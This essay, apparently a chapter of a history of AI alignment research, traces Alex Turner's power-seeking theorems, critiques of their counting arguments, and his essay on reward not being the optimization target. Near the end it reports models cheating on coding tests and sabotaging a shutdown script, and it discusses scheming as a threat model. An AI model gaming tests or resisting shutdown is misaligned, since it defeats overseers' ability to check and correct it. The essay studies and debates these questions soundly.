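The conclusion about trained agents also depends on how training shapes their goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that a highly trained agent might pursue goals of its own, and that training with different rewards would produce different goals. But they acknowledged in a footnote that training an agent with a reward does not ensure that it will try to maximize that reward in new situations. Ngo's second objection therefore still stood, because a proof about most reward functions does not yet cover most of the goals that agents learn.

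## What did conference publication add, what did it cost, and how does Turner judge it now?

Conference publication brought Turner's power-seeking argument to readers outside the forums, but it took several hundred hours of rewriting. Turner now fears that the best-known paper misleads people about how trained AI systems behave.

### An argument that outsiders could cite

Two of Turner's papers were NeurIPS spotlights, the SafeLife paper in 2020 and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in 2021. Turner was proud of both, and he also wanted the second to persuade people who didn't read the forums. While revising it, he wrote in the comments on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that he would not take the argument to Yann LeCun and other sceptical AI researchers until it had passed peer review. NeurIPS reviewers had already seen an earlier draft. Two liked it very much,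 and a third wrote a very negative review but, according to Turner, had found real shortcomings.

Victoria Krakovna, then at DeepMind, said in 2022 that she often referred colleagues to the published paper, especially those who worked on reinforcement learning, when explaining why agents with different goals might seek the same means. She thought a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*. Turner thinks the 2022 retargetability paper is an even better reference, because it also appeared at a top conference and has at least a chance of applying to realistic agents.

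Philosophers also took up the 2021 paper. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats it as the model on which most later power-seeking theorems build. He lists three follow-ups as evidence of a large literature, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Turner co-wrote one, Krakovna co-wrote another, and the third is a chapter on brain enhancement by a different Turner, apparently included by mistake. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad set out five challenges to this group of theorems.

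Nobody can tell how much of this attention came from publishing at NeurIPS. When Turner began, he knew of only one earlier attempt to prove similar results, so people might have cited his theorems wherever they appeared. Krakovna's remark is the best evidence that the venue mattered, but she was comparing a formal conference paper with an informal one. The mathematics may have impressed her colleagues as much as the conference's name did.

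### What counting reward functions leaves out

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but he asks whether they support the claim that many AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money helps with most of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law.

His main objection is to the counting. Suppose a man can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, so one of the two possible arrangements favours robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, there would be 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and a crime would come out best in 18 of them. Yet the man is no more likely to commit a crime than before, because he acts on the values he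 got from his upbringing, which were not assigned at random.

The same goes for the robot that could shut down or settle in one of two rooms. Four of the six ways to assign its rewards favour staying on. This count would help predict the robot's behaviour if slightly different training could easily have given it any of the other assignments. But Turner and colleagues' model includes neither training nor learning of values, so the theorems can't establish that it could have. Thorstad thinks this is implausible for an intelligent agent that can learn values and whose designers chose its training environment reasonably well.

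This is a convincing objection to using the count as a forecast. Thorstad's own forecast is less secure. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could reach that conclusion and still not care. Whether it cares depends on what training does, which neither the theorems nor Thorstad's example can settle.

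Turner also objects that the theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without wanting to disempower anyone. His other objection is that designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The same counting argument would then imply that most reward functions favour going there.

A forum reader had noticed something similar in the comments on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. The reader suggested that people would have found the same mathematics reassuring if Turner had described the result as "optimal agents tend to avoid irreversible changes". Turner replied that agents keep their options open only to use them up later, but he agreed that nobody should change their mind too much because of the result.

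By then Turner had largely come to agree with the critics. In his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he attacked a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. According to that argument, far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Turner quoted a reply by two other researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, which considers a neural network trained on some four-digit addition problems. A function can fit those problems and still give any answers at all to new ones, so almost all the functions that fit get new problems wrong. By that count, the network should fail on new problems, but in practice such networks learn to add, because training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data. In a footnote, Turner called himself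 "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named his two power-seeking papers.

### What the papers cost

After the 2020 revision, the main paper was nine pages long, and Turner had added three and a half pages in an appendix just to explore the definition of power-seeking. Some of the work went into correcting the error that forum readers had found in his original claim, which he would have had to do even if he had never submitted the paper to NeurIPS or anywhere else.

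The review Turner praised most warmly came from LessWrong rather than the conference. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post there and objected that an MDP represents the whole world as a single state, which makes it hard to talk about resources or about several agents competing for them. Wentworth compared the real world to a strategy game, where players can create or destroy almost anything over time, but only by spending resources, so anyone with long-term plans competes for the same few things. Turner told Wentworth, "You're right", and wrote that he always hoped for reviews like this on his academic papers but rarely got them. The NeurIPS paper kept the single-state model, and its claim about resources remained a conjecture.

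In a 2022 retrospective on his doctorate, Turner described a more personal drawback. Unsure of his credentials, he had set out to earn respect first, and he came to focus on "seeming smart and defensible". He worried about upvotes, winning arguments and someone tearing one of his posts apart, as well as about academic reviewers. Forum publication is faster than conference publication, but it tempted Turner in the same way to protect himself from criticism.

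He also thought he had stayed with problems he found comfortable. In 2019 Daniel Filan advised him to sketch the whole alignment problem. Turner didn't feel ready and kept reading papers and proving theorems, because it felt good to finish something with clear boundaries. He later wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

Krakovna had also given up impact measures and agreed with Turner about them, but she asked why he regretted the power-seeking work. Turner asked her to imagine someone looking back and saying that alignment might never have been solved without it. This sounded unrealistic to him, though he admitted that the same test can make almost any research look unimportant. Krakovna found the scenario plausible. She wrote that researchers might use his definitions to build systems without power-seeking incentives, and that the paper was already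 helping to convince machine learning researchers that alignment is hard.

The forum user Ofer thought this persuasive use was itself a risk. In 2021, before NeurIPS accepted the paper, Ofer wrote that people should probably not use it for outreach even if a top conference took it, and especially should not cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about alignment. Ofer added that the title could still give the impression that the paper was such a proof, and that an influential critic of AI risk arguments already seemed to think an earlier version had formalised the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner replied that this had been good advice a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He still agreed with it, but said he had since qualified his claims more carefully than most authors do and saw no need to repeat the warning.

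Turner later shared the worry that the paper would mislead people, because he came to doubt that its theorems describe trained agents at all. Ofer, by contrast, had mainly asked which environments the theorems covered.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner explained the reason in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay grew out of many conversations with Quintin Pope, who kept challenging his assumptions about alignment. Turner wasn't sure which of them had thought of the idea first.

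The essay is about what reward does during training. In the simplest version of the algorithms Turner had in mind, a network in state s takes an action a and then receives a reward r. The algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last part is the direction of change that makes the network more likely to choose that action in that state, and α is a constant that scales the step. The reward only determines how large the step is and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone want more of it.

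For example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does and could press it, but its training has given it habits for dealing with rubbish, not for pressing the button. If the robot cares about clearing up rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

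Turner concluded that a trained agent need not care about reward, and that a reward function is not a statement of the agent's goals. This undermines the usual reading of the power-seeking theorems, which show what would be optimal under each reward function. Using them to forecast how trained agents will behave requires assuming that an agent trained on a reward function ends up pursuing it. Turner had assumed this throughout his doctorate without noticing. In his 2024 memo, he wrote that the assumption had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems.

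Several researchers thought Turner had overstated his case in the essay. Ngo agreed with the basic point but thought fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed. He also objected to Turner's advice to stop looking for reward functions that are safe to maximise, because improving the reward is one of the few ways developers can shape what an agent learns. Two researchers who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) said that the paper already contained the idea. Turner replied that they had still called reward an "objective", which he thought encouraged the confusion. After rereading some older work, he accepted that at least a few people had understood the point before him.

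Another critic complained that Turner treated one family of algorithms as if it were all of reinforcement learning. Some systems choose an action by searching through possible futures and comparing the rewards in each, and these do aim at reward. Turner agreed about systems that get most of their ability from such a search. In 2023 he added a note that the essay was about algorithms that do not plan with a model of the world.

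Turner made a more important concession in 2025. He had argued in the essay that an agent is unlikely to think about reward early in training, so training would have no such thoughts to reinforce. But a language model learns from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and he wrote that he hadn't realised this could lead it to think about reward from the start. Training might then strengthen those thoughts.

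Experiments with recent models have found behaviour that looks like both reward-seeking and shutdown avoidance, though its causes are less clear. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on tests that its code was supposed to pass. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay for LessWrong, took this as a real example of reward-seeking but was unsure how strategic such behaviour would become. The same year, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting in a similar test once its instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. A model that has learned to put finishing its tasks above almost everything else could behave like this without valuing reward or survival for its own sake.

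### Amending the record

In January 2023 Turner added disclaimers about reward to the arXiv version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and he thought they made the paper "at least passable". He was also uneasy about announcing the retargetability paper on the forum, because he felt that sharing the result would worsen existing confusions about AI and utility maximisation.

That May, Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims were correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed the essay on reward, and he planned to add the same warning to related posts.

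In October 2024 Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop potentially misleading people into using optimal policies to forecast what trained agents will do. On the same page, he said he felt happy and proud looking back on his thesis and the 281 theorems he had proved. He can hold both views because he thinks the mathematics is right but he misapplied it.

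How easily an author can act on such second thoughts depends on where the work appeared. Turner could add a warning to the forum post at any time, and everyone who opens the post now sees it. However, his earlier rewrite had already replaced most of the text its first readers were discussing. On arXiv he could add a new version alongside the old ones, but an author can't revise a paper in the conference proceedings this way. Retraction would be a poor fit because it is mainly for unreliable findings and misconduct, and Turner stands by the proofs.

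The corrections also don't reach as many readers as the paper. Thorstad cites the version in the NeurIPS proceedings but none of Turner's later warnings, so his readers don't learn that Turner had already accepted much of the main objection.

Turner still worries about AI despite his doubts about the theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he worried about states misusing AI and about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects, but he saw no good evidence that future language models would become an existential threat without such instructions. By October 2026 he was more pessimistic. EconoTimes reported that he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and said this could happen without anyone telling an AI to do it. He urged companies to slow their largest training runs.

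### Leaving the forum

Turner switched from theory to experiments at the end of 2022 because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete impact, and because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch had persuaded him that such arguments achieved little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and then wait for them to ask how he had done it.

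Early in 2023 Turner found that subtracting a set of numbers, called a "steering vector," from a maze-solving network's internal activity made the network ignore the cheese it had learned to seek. He and his team then used a similar method to change what a language model wrote. Steering vectors inspired dozens of follow-up papers.

In 2024 Turner moved his writing to his own website, where he republished all 120 of his LessWrong posts. He wrote that LessWrong and parts of the community around it did not meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health", and left most of the details for another time. His site has a public record of every edit but no comments. Readers can email him instead, and he offers $50 to anyone who finds an analogy in his recent posts that he can't justify. He says on his LessWrong profile that he doesn't use the site much any more.
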